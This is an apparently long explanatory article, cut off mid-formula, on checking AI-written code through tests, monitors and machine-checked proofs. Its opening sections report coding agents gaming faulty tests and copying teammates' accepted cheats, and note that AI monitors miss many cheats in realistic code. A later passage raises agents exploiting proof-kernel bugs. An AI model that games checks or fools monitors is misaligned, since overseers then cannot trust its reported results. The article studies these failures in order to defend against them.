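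Only 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule when working alone. In teams, agents could see what their colleagues had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the record still displayed them, and 34% of the agents who saw them cheated too. Vaid suggests two reasons why agents copy cheats: an accepted cheat looks like permission, and any cheat shows how to pass a test that correct code fails. The second reason would explain why even rejected cheats led agents to cheat.

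The behaviour also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Yet on the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment with a single conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, so starting each task with a new agent seems to remove most of the effect.

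Warnings from other agents worked well if they came early. In one set of teams, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One message pointing out the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. A team can still act on these results by correcting faulty tests quickly and keeping rejected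 cheats out of the records that other agents read.

### Keeping the tests honest

Hiding the tests is the most effective defence against an agent that fits its code to them. In ImpossibleBench, it reduced successful gaming to almost nothing, but it also made agents worse at the ordinary tasks because they could no longer learn from failed tests. Many teams could compromise by showing the agent some tests and hiding the rest until the end.

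Tests have to be new as well as hidden. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the request didn't mention, but the model remembered it from Django's published release notes. A model is less likely to remember such details about a company's private code than about a famous open-source project.

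Someone other than the code's author should write the hidden tests from the specification, so that the tests don't repeat the author's misreadings. A second agent might still misread the request in the same way, but an engineer can reduce this risk by supplying test cases. The developer of DoltLite, a database written entirely by agents, says that ideas for new tests may be the most valuable thing a person adds to the project (DoltHub, 2026).

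Good tests can still leave out a whole requirement. The Salesforce team that Pandey describes kept a table linking each requirement to the code that implements it and a test that checks it. An empty test cell shows that a requirement has no test, even if every existing test passes. But the table can't reveal a requirement that the team forgot to write down, or a test that checks its requirement badly.

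Teams should also prevent agents from changing the tests that judge them. The grader in *FrogNano* (2026), a project that trains a small coding agent, restores the original test files before scoring, so weakening a test doesn't affect the score. In ImpossibleBench, making the tests read-only helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which usually cheated by editing them, but read-only tests can't stop an agent from treating 7 as an exception. The software that runs the tests needs protecting too. Wu and colleagues describe an older experiment on repairing the program that runs PHP code. The repaired program helped run its own tests, so a bad repair could affect the result. They also recommend recording which tests ran, since a report of no failures may mean that the software skipped some.

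Willison advises checking that a new test fails without the change, which an engineer can do by running it on the old version and then on the new one. This shows only that the test distinguishes those two versions. A test that expects a £12 refund for one £12 mug fails before the refund feature exists and passes afterwards, but it would also pass if the new code refunded £12 for every item, whatever its price. Mutation testing goes further by making many small changes to the code and checking whether the tests fail after each one.

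Another AI model can monitor for cheating, but it misses a lot in complicated code. On ImpossibleBench, AI monitors caught 86–89% of cheats on short problems and only 42–65% on realistic ones. Giving agents an alternative to cheating helped more. When agents could stop and ask for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of realistic tasks fell from 54% to 9%, although Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. A team could check its own agent for cheating by planting one test that plainly contradicts the request. It is a good sign if the agent reports the test, but if it makes the test pass, the team has reason to trust its other passes less.

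## What can a machine-checked proof establish?

A machine-checked proof covers every input in the specification, so an agent can't succeed by fitting its code to the cases it has seen. It also works when the checker is weaker than the author, because a proof, like a factorisation, can be much easier to check than to find. How the agent found the proof doesn't matter. A small program called a proof kernel checks the complete proof by confirming that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

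Repeated attempts weaken the evidence from random tests but not from a machine-checked proof, because an invalid proof fails the check every time. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the agent has to try again.

Engineers still have to understand the statement that the agent proved. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how a cryptography company used Claude to prove results about its own protocols. Claude could work on the proofs with little human involvement, but writing the definitions and statements that the proofs relied on was harder. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it.

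### From code to logical conditions

The usual way to prove things about programs goes back to Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare in the late 1960s. It starts from a contract with a precondition and a postcondition. A tool then works out which logical statements, called verification conditions, must be true for the code to meet the contract.

Suppose the mug shop's code contains the line `paid_out = paid_out + refund`, and the postcondition is that `paid_out` must not exceed `total`. The tool works backwards. It replaces `paid_out` in the postcondition with `paid_out + refund`, which gives the condition that must hold before the line runs:

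paid_out + refund ≤ total.

If the precondition or an earlier check in the code guarantees this, the line is safe. Otherwise, the proof fails at that line, and the engineer can see what is missing.

Loops are harder because the tool can't work backwards through a loop without knowing how many times it will run. The solution is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and after every round. A proof has to show that the invariant holds at the start, that each round preserves it, and that it implies the result when the loop stops. The first two steps establish by induction that the invariant holds after any number of rounds.

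### A proof that binary search works

An earlier example was a function that finds the first position of a number x in a sorted list, counting from 0, and returns −1 if x isn't there. Binary search does this quickly by repeatedly looking at the middle of the list and discarding the half that can't contain the answer. In the code below, n is the length of the list, and `//` divides and rounds down.

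```
low = 0
high = n
while low < high:
    mid = (low + high) // 2
    if list[mid] < x:
        low = mid + 1
    else:
        high = mid
if low < n and list[low] == x:
    return low
return -1
```

For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and x = 20, the loop runs three times.

| Round | low | high | mid | Number at mid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 20 | high becomes 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 20 | high becomes 1 |
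| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | low becomes 1 |

Now `low` and `high` are both 1, the number at position 1 is 20, and the function returns 1.

The precondition is that the list is sorted. The postcondition is that the function returns the first position of x, or −1 if x is absent. The invariant has three parts:

- 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ n;
- every number before position `low` is smaller than x;
- every number at position `high` or later is at least x.

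**At the start,** `low` is 0 and `high` is n. There are no numbers before position 0 or from position n onward, so the second and third parts are automatically true.

In each round, `low` is less than `high`, so `mid` is at least `low` and less than `high`, which makes it a valid position in the list. If the number at `mid` is smaller than x, so is every number before it, because the list is sorted. The code can therefore move `low` to `mid + 1`, which is at most `high`. If the number at `mid` is at least x, so is every number after it, and the code can move `high` down to `mid`, which is at least `low`. All three parts of the invariant still hold in both cases.

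When the search ends, `low` equals `high`. Every number before that position is smaller than x, and every number from there on is at least x. If the number at that position is x, it is the first x in the list. If it is larger than x, all later numbers are too, so x is absent. If `low` equals n, every number in the list is smaller than x, so x is absent.

The loop also always stops. The distance between `low` and `high` is a whole number that shrinks in every round, so it eventually reaches 0. Because it at least halves each time, a list of a million numbers takes at most 20 rounds.

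This last condition catches a mistake that is easy to miss when reading the code. Suppose the agent writes `low = mid` instead of `low = mid + 1`. The invariant still holds after every round. But if `low` is 0, `high` is 1 and the number at position 0 is smaller than x, `mid` is 0 and nothing changes, so the loop runs forever. The verifier would report that it can't prove that the distance shrinks.

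The argument above treats `low + high` as a whole number with no upper limit, but many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. In a list of more than about a billion numbers, the sum can exceed this maximum and become negative. Java's standard library had this fault for about nine years, until Joshua Bloch described it in 2006. A verifier that models 32-bit numbers requires the sum to fit, so the proof fails until someone rewrites the line as `mid = low + (high - low) // 2`.

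### Solvers and proof kernels

Engineers can prove verification conditions with an automatic solver or by producing a proof for a kernel to check.

A solver looks for a counterexample. For binary search, it might look for a list and values of `low`, `high` and x that satisfy the invariant before a round but break it afterwards. If the solver shows that no such values exist, it has proved the condition. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, works this way. It can prove many conditions without human help, but Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that users often have to supply loop invariants and other hints, which takes knowledge of logic that most developers lack. Dafny's developers built a tool that has language models add these hints.

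An engineer has to read the precondition and postcondition but doesn't need to check those hints. If an agent proposes a false invariant, the proof of the first or second argument fails. If the invariant is true but too weak, the proof of the third fails. For example, without the third part of the binary search invariant, the verifier couldn't show that x is absent when the function returns −1.

The other approach is to write out a proof in full. One step in the binary search proof might use the rule that if a ≤ b and b < c, then a < c. Here a is an earlier number in the list, b is the number at `mid` and c is x. The kernel checks that earlier steps established a ≤ b and b < c for exactly these values. It can do this without any information about what a search is or why the agent chose the rule.

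The choice between a solver and Lean changes how much software the engineer has to trust. A solver is a large program, and a bug could make it report a proof where none exists. Lean is also large, but its creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) that users have to trust only its kernel to trust a proof. They can also export a proof and run it through other checkers, two of which come with proofs of their own correctness.

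Full proofs have been harder to produce for large programs. In June 2026, Lean (2026) listed several tools that generate verification conditions inside Lean, including Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into Lean. But it noted that generating conditions inside proof assistants had not yet scaled. Over the following months, agents proved properties of compiled programs with thousands of instructions.

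### Proofs that a kind of fault is absent

The easiest properties to specify apply to almost any program. For example, no program should read memory that doesn't belong to it. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes an open campaign to prove properties like this about the code that most Rust programs build on. Rust prevents many memory errors automatically, but not all. Contributors used several verification tools to look for the rest, such as reads beyond the end of a list and uses of memory that the program hasn't yet filled. The campaign covers only some of the ways Rust code can misbehave, and it doesn't aim to show that every function returns the right answer.

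In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied the same idea to existing software on a much larger scale. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software.

The developers of these libraries had already written small programs that let a fuzzer call the library code. Anthropic turned the expected outcomes of those fuzz tests into formal specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the specifications require each program to exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude proved this for 239 programs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof tool similar to Lean, checked the proofs.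 The work took a few weeks.

Fuzzing could never cover all those inputs, because the number of possible files under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

The proofs are also far too long for anyone to read. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports a total length that would take more than five and a half years to read at one line per second without a break. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. People don't have to read the proofs, because the kernel checks them, but they do have to check what the 239 specifications cover.

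Trying to prove that code never crashes is also a good way to find bugs that make it crash. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One, in the XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for some data.

The guarantee covers only the parts of each library that the small programs call, compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that most computers don't use. It also assumes a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a particular model of how Linux behaves. It doesn't establish that the libraries do anything useful, because even a program that exits as soon as it starts meets the specification. This last limit matters less for libraries people already use than for new code, though engineers should still check that Claude's fixes didn't remove anything users need.

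A failed proof attempt is harder to interpret than a successful one. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for programs that Claude couldn't prove. Any of those programs might contain a bug, or might be safe for a reason Claude didn't find.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a project in which the two security companies wrote a Lean proof about a complete program for x86, the processor design in most PCs and servers. The program uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, and the proof covers its whole run, from when Linux starts it to when it exits.

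Much of the work is unrelated to the program's purpose. Before the program's own code runs, glibc prepares memory and selects versions of common functions to suit the processor. Even glibc's function for comparing two pieces of text is complicated. The version selected on Zellic's machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the equivalent in musl, the simpler library that Anthropic used, has 14 instructions and 4 jumps on RISC-V.

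Leip's statement requires every run that reaches the program's own code to end in a specified way. It allows a run to crash or get stuck earlier, during glibc's preparation, but restricts what the run could have output by then. The proof also assumes that the program runs on the exact processor of Zellic's test machine and that Linux never refuses a request for memory. Human experts guided the AI models throughout, and the companies published the result about six weeks after starting the project.

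Proofs about compiled code take more work than proofs about source code, but they rule out more faults. If a compiler mistranslates a correct program, as Anthropic's C compiler did with the unsigned numbers, a proof about the source code won't reveal it. A proof about the machine instructions covers whatever the compiler produced.

### Proofs that a program does its job

To prove that a program does its job, someone has to specify what that job is. For lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib that Claude wrote, the main theorem has roughly this form:

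for all data d under a gigabyte and all levels l, decompress(compress(d, l)) = d.

The lean-zip theorem is much more informative than a proof that nothing crashes. It means that nobody using a backup program that relies on lean-zip will lose a file because compression altered it, whatever the file contains and whatever the compression level.

Like any round-trip theorem, this one doesn't show that other programs can read the compressed files. Claude has also worked on the Linux kernel's version of zlib, and OpenNET reports that it proved that this code meets RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. A program that returned every file unchanged would fail to meet the standard, which requires a header and a checksum that ordinary files don't have.

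Published standards are a good source of specifications because experts have already argued over them. Microsoft uses this approach for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. In Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, agents write the proofs and the intermediate properties, such as loop invariants, while people focus on reviewing the formal versions of the standards and the main properties. Deterministic software handles compilation and proof checking, so people don't have to check the proofs and no model is involved in checking them.

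In November 2026, Google DeepMind used AlphaProof Code to verify part of the messaging app Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that AlphaProof Code's agents verified the core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. Researchers had long studied the design of Signal's protocol, but a mistake in the code can leak a key even when the design is sound.

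According to Schock's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the agents worked for four weeks. Human experts decided what to prove, Signal's staff commented on the method, and people had to review only about 1% of the codebase. It is unclear how many lines that was. Kohli and Chaudhuri report that the proofs run to over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports about 6.5 million. If the 1% refers to the Lean code, people still had a lot to review, between about 30,000 and 65,000 lines.

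DeepMind also tested whether the system would detect real bugs by putting two that Signal had already fixed back into a separate copy of the code. Both times, the agents proved that the copy was unsafe. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a failure to prove the code safe, because it shows that the specification excludes those two bugs and that the fault lies in the code. Two known bugs are a small sample, though, and provide little evidence about other kinds of faults.

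As with the 123 libraries, the result applies to a small program built for the purpose. EconoTimes notes that the result covers sessions and messages between two people, not all of Signal's library. A user of the app also depends on the software that displays and stores messages and the software that runs the phone.

### Checking a design

Some faults come from how programs interact, even when each one works as intended. Suppose the mug shop has two servers, and a customer clicks "refund" twice, sending one request to each server. Both check whether the shop has already refunded the mug, then pay the customer and record the refund. If both check before either records a refund, the customer gets £24 for a £12 mug.

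Those four steps can happen in six different orders, and in four of them the servers pay the customer twice. An ordinary test would probably miss this, because each server usually pays a few milliseconds after checking. A model checker tries all the orders. It takes a simplified description of a system, called a model, and explores every state the system can reach. If a state breaks a rule, the model checker prints the sequence of steps that led to that state, which an engineer can follow without reading the code.

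Engineers often write such models in TLA+, a language for describing systems whose parts act at the same time. Writing one used to take a specialist. Specula, an open-source project, has AI agents read a system's code and write the TLA+ model. It also compares the model with recordings of the real system to check that their behavior matches. A model checker can then search the model for faults, and engineers can try to reproduce those faults in the real system.

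Even casual use of this method can find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) recount in *The proof is in the spec* how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe a software toolkit in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs, some of which depended on the order of events, like the double refund. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct, since the formal model might leave something out. The formal model may also cover only a small case, such as three servers when the real system has fifty.

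One way to ensure that code matches its model is to prove that the two are equivalent. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes doing this for the blockchain Monad, which needed a rule to ensure that accounts keep enough money in reserve to pay their fees. Category started the proof when it had only a written design, and found bugs in the design before anyone had implemented it. It later proved that the C++ function was equivalent to the model. Finding the bugs early saved work, because nobody had to rewrite code that depended on a bad design.

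### Could proof become routine?

Until recently, proofs took so much work that engineers wrote them for only a few critical systems. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Kleppmann reports that, as of 2009, verifying its 8,700 lines of C had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day per line of code. At that rate, verifying the 717,725 lines of the coding agent that Abenhaïm changed would take about 1,650 person-years.

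Kleppmann argues that most software has gone without proofs because bugs cost less than the work needed to rule them out, partly because users, rather than developers, bear much of the cost of bugs. If agents make proofs cheap, many more programs become worth proving correct. Kleppmann would also rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and expects that developers will eventually ignore generated code, as they already ignore the machine instructions a compiler produces.

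De Moura argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, the essay that describes lean-zip, that writing code by hand used to force programmers to think carefully, and that agents remove that pressure. De Moura would replace it with a demand for proof, starting with components that many other programs share, such as cryptography, compression and the code that reads common file formats. One proof of a shared component can benefit everyone who uses it, so the proof may be worthwhile even if it takes a lot of work.

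Proofs have quickly become easier to produce. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early version of Claude Code could complete many proof steps, but it needed an expert to manage its work. Language models have since proved the four properties of ImperialViolet's Zstandard decompressor in about 20 minutes. Experts still guided Zellic's work and decided what to prove about Signal, so Kleppmann's prediction of full automation hasn't come true for the hardest projects. But experts now spend much less of their time on the proofs.

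Not every team will probably work this way, because much ordinary software consists of screens and forms, and no proof can show whether a checkout page is confusing. But there are usually rules behind the screens that engineers can state exactly. For instance, a visitor who hasn't logged in must not be able to change anyone's order. An engineer could prove that the code enforces this rule, assuming that the database either saves a change or reports an error, and then test the database separately.

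Changing requirements are a more serious problem. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that many, if not most, changes to ordinary software also change its formal specification, for example by altering the form of an output. It presents this as common wisdom among specialists and gives no data. The claim seems right for specifications that define exactly what a program does, but broader rules last longer. If the mug shop replaces its three-for-two offer with a student discount, the formula for refunds has to change, but the rules that refunds must not exceed payments and that the code must never crash can stay the same.

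A proof may have to change even when the specification stays the same. *formal verification goes mainstream 2026* describes proofs as brittle because a small change to the code can force a lot of rework. Proofs about compiled programs are especially brittle, since a new compiler version can produce different instructions from the same source code. The essay on theorem proving adds that AI-written formal models can be correct but very hard to prove anything about, much as working code can be hard to maintain.

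Agents can also redo the proof when the code changes. Nobody has to understand the old proof to replace it, and the kernel checks the new one just as strictly. Upkeep then takes computing instead of experts' time, but it can still be too slow. If every change to Signal's code required another four weeks of proof, its developers couldn't release urgent fixes. Agents would have to reuse most of the old proof. This is easier if the code consists of small parts with their own contracts, so that a change to one part leaves the proofs of the others intact. A team could also test every change as usual and renew the proofs only before major releases, as long as it remembers that the code in between has no proof.

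## What can still be wrong when the proof checks?

A proof kernel confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, but someone still has to check that the premises are true. The trusted base is everything that a guarantee depends on but doesn't establish. It can be large even for the eleven lines of binary search in the previous section.

| Layer | What must be right for binary search |
|---|---|
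| Specification | The caller wants the first position of x, not just any position. |
| Model of the machine | The computer's whole numbers behave like the ones in the proof. |
| Proof kernel | The kernel rejects every invalid step. |
| Compiler | The machine instructions have the same effect as the source code. |
| Hardware | The processor carries out those instructions correctly. |
| Surroundings | The list is sorted, and no other part of the program changes it during the search. |

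### Specifications that nobody compared with the code

A mistake in a formal specification can last a long time if nobody completes the proof that would reveal it. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography firm, found one in libcrux, a library of encryption code. The mistake was in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard way of agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had been there since the first version in August 2024. Trying to prove that the code matched the specification should have exposed the mismatch, but the developers had put the module on a list of those whose proofs the tool accepts without checking. The project's status file still marked the module "yes" on all three counts.

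In *Verification Theatre*, Nadim Kobeissi (2026) of the same firm lists thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped formal verification in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in code that had no proofs. One of these, a byte-order error, caused real decryption failures in part of Signal's protocol.

A developer of libcrux largely agrees about where bugs occur. The developer writes in Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that over the past decade, bugs have kept appearing in unverified wrappers and interface code, while large verified components have stayed free of them. That can only mean that nobody has found any in those components. Both accounts suggest that before relying on a "formally verified" library, an engineer should find out which parts have proofs and whether a tool checked them.

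### Numbers that are too large

A valid proof can still rest on false assumptions about the machine that runs the code. The classic example is integer overflow in binary search. In his book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley argued step by step that a binary search was correct, but his argument assumed that integers can't overflow. Twenty years later, Joshua Bloch pointed out that Bentley's code had the same overflow bug as Java's binary search.

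Suppose a list has 1.5 billion numbers and x is near the end. In the first round, `mid` is 750,000,000, so `low` becomes 750,000,001. In the second round, the code calculates

low + high = 750,000,001 + 1,500,000,000 = 2,250,000,001.

This sum exceeds the 32-bit maximum of 2,147,483,647, so it wraps around to −2,044,967,295, which is 2<sup>32</sup> too low. The program halves that to about −1.02 billion and looks for a number at that negative position. A Java program then stops with an error, while a C program might read unrelated memory.

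The proof relies on `mid` being at least `low`. This is always true of whole numbers without an upper limit, but it is false here because the program's numbers have one. Ordinary tests were unlikely to reveal the fault because few people searched lists of a billion numbers. An engineer who can't follow a proof can still ask what kind of numbers it uses.

A similar overflow turned up in code that lean-zip, the proved compression program, relies on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes giving lean-zip's code to a Claude agent with a set of fuzzing tools, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. More than 105 million runs found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but they found the overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that Lean programs depend on while they run.

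To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. If n was 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the largest unsigned 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program then read data into a space far too small for it. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. The theorem about lean-zip was still true of the mathematical functions it describes, but a real program also needs the runtime to manage memory correctly.

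Faults can also enter when a tool translates code into the language of the proof. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) studied hax, which translates Rust into the proof language F\*, and found that some translation steps can distort properties that matter for security. As a result, a proof about the translated code may not apply to the Rust program.

### Bugs in the proof kernel

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker, both accepted the proof, but it was invalid.

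de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how this happened. Lean users can define new kinds of data that contain other kinds, and the kernel rewrites some of these definitions into a simpler form. If a definition had a parameter that it never used, the rewriting dropped the parameter before the kernel had checked what the author put there. An invalid expression in that position could make the kernel accept a proof of "false". Any statement follows from a contradiction, including "this program is correct".

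Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. Nanoda did check the dropped parameter, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed a week earlier. Because of that bug, the old nanoda also accepted the expression that Kumar's proof put in the position Lean didn't check. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

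Patrick Hulin had already found another fault that summer with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialised in security to find more. The August release notes, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list fixes for five bugs that could let Lean accept an invalid proof, and for a sixth that possibly could. Invalid proofs that exploited two of these bugs could also pass comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted authors, unless the user also ran an external checker.

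Repeated attempts don't weaken a machine-checked proof if the kernel is sound, but if the kernel has a bug, each attempt is another chance to trigger it. Running a second kernel helps only if it rejects the invalid proof that the first accepts. Two kernels with unrelated bugs would rarely accept the same invalid proof by accident, but an agent looking for a proof that passes both can write one that exploits both bugs.

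Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) reports knowing of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Checking a proof separately also means storing it in full, which Paulson sees as a burden taken on for a backup that may fail too. Paulson prefers a design in which the programming language lets only a small kernel create theorems, which removes the need to store proofs.

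De Moura's account, published two days later, weakens Paulson's objection, because nanoda caught all the mistakes Selsam found. De Moura also argues for keeping complete proofs, because a separate program can then check them without trusting the software that produced them. Such a check matters more when the author is an AI agent whose code runs on the same machine and could tamper with the kernel's memory. The danger seems mostly theoretical so far. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that no agent he has seen tried to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

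### Kernels with their own proofs

Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels and proving one of them sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four that now come with Lean in addition to the official one: nanoda and lean4lean, which already existed, and con-leche and con-ron, which are new. The command `lake check --paranoid` exports a project's proofs and rechecks them with every kernel, inside a sandbox that limits what the code can do to the computer.

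Con-leche comes with a proof that it is consistent, meaning that it never accepts a proof of "false". Claude wrote the kernel and this proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a model built from set theory, so it assumes that set theory contains no contradiction. The new kernel is also fast. It checks the 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds using eight threads. When Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, people used con-leche to check it.

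Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, which is somewhat circular. Other kernels can check the same proof, which reduces the problem. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, and the overflow that kirancodes found shows that this is a real risk. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Rust's compiler is unlikely to share any given fault in Lean's compiler.

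De Moura says the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale to the largest proofs. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines, and another project has over 50 million.

A user can also be misled without any fault in the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean's editor displaying blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof a few lines long, because of a bug in the runtime code that extracts substrings. Those check marks are enough to show that a theorem has a proof in everyday work, but not when nobody has read the proof.

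### Compilers, hardware and surroundings

Some compilers come with proofs, but these may not cover every part. Kirancodes recalls a 2011 study that tested CompCert, a C compiler with such a proof, on random programs generated by Csmith. The study found no bugs in the verified optimisation stages, but found some in the unverified part that first processes the source code.

Engineers can use a verified compiler or prove properties of the machine instructions directly, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind did. They can also replace the compiler with a smaller tool. Lean describes one example, SampCert, which generates the random noise that Amazon uses to protect individuals' data in published statistics. SampCert's developers built their own tool to convert the proved code into runnable code, so they have to trust that tool instead of the Lean compiler.

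A proof about machine instructions still assumes that the processor follows its manual. In 1994, users learned that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong, such as calculating 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Proving a program correct would not have prevented these errors when it ran. Memory can also fail at random, as when a stray particle flips a bit. Rerunning a proof check on another computer makes it unlikely that such a fault affects the verdict, but the finished program needs its own protection, such as memory that detects errors.

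The surroundings include everything that supplies the program's inputs or shares its resources. In lean-zip, no theorems covered the code that opens ZIP archives. That code read the size of the contents from an index inside the archive and requested that much memory without checking it against the file's actual size. A tiny file whose index listed a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program.

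Assumptions about a program's surroundings can also stop being true. The guidance software of the European rocket Ariane 4 stored a value related to sideways speed in 16 bits, which allow numbers up to 32,767. Engineers had correctly worked out that Ariane 4 could never exceed this limit, so they left out a check for larger values. Ariane 5 reused the software in 1996 but gained sideways speed faster. The number overflowed, the guidance system shut down, and the rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds after launch.

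### Security software that agents proved

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), from the German security company secunet, is the most informative study of how these layers fail in practice. Philipp had coding agents write security software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proofs. The software includes encryption routines, programs for secure connections and a messaging client. The agents first ran GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8. Philipp gave high-level direction and reviewed the results, but left the code and proofs to the agents, apart from one component whose code and contracts a person had written.

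SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, turns code and contracts into proof obligations, another name for verification conditions, and passes them to automatic solvers. It can provide three levels of guarantee:

- Data flow: the code never uses a variable before giving it a value.
- Absence of run-time errors: the code also never overflows a number, reads past the end of a list or fails in similar ways.
- Functional correctness: the code also computes what its specification requires.

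GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations for 77,700 lines of code. That total is a poor measure of how much of the software does the right thing, because it combines all three levels of proof. The agents proved functional correctness for the code that reads digital certificates and for a few routines with simple mathematics, such as the AES cipher. For all of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers and every program for secure connections, they proved only the absence of run-time errors. A routine that always returned the same secret key could pass that proof. The total also includes 5,039 obligations for the component with human-written code.

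Philipp estimates that this approach needed 20 to 40 times less human time than doing the work by hand. The estimate rests on one encryption method, FrodoKEM. A junior developer took about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable version and prove that it had no run-time errors. The agents' version took about six hours of supervision:

240 / 6 = 40.

Counting the time for review and for preparing the agents' instructions lowers the ratio to about 20. Philipp rightly calls the comparison only illustrative, since an experienced developer might have needed far less than six weeks, and other software could give a different ratio. Still, agents clearly did most of the work. FrodoKEM, ML-KEM and a prototype for SSH, the standard for logging in to remote computers, together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 of computing.

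#### Defects that survived the proofs

FrodoKEM comes in several sizes and hides a message by spreading its bits over a table of numbers. The agent's code always put two bits in each number, which is right only for the smallest size. GNATprove reported no errors, because the code never overflowed or read the wrong memory, and the smallest size also passed its tests. The fault appeared when the code ran on the larger sizes' official test cases, which list inputs with their correct outputs.

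In the SSH program, the agent swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. The standard derives each key by applying a scrambling function, called a hash, to four pieces of data in a fixed order:

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id),

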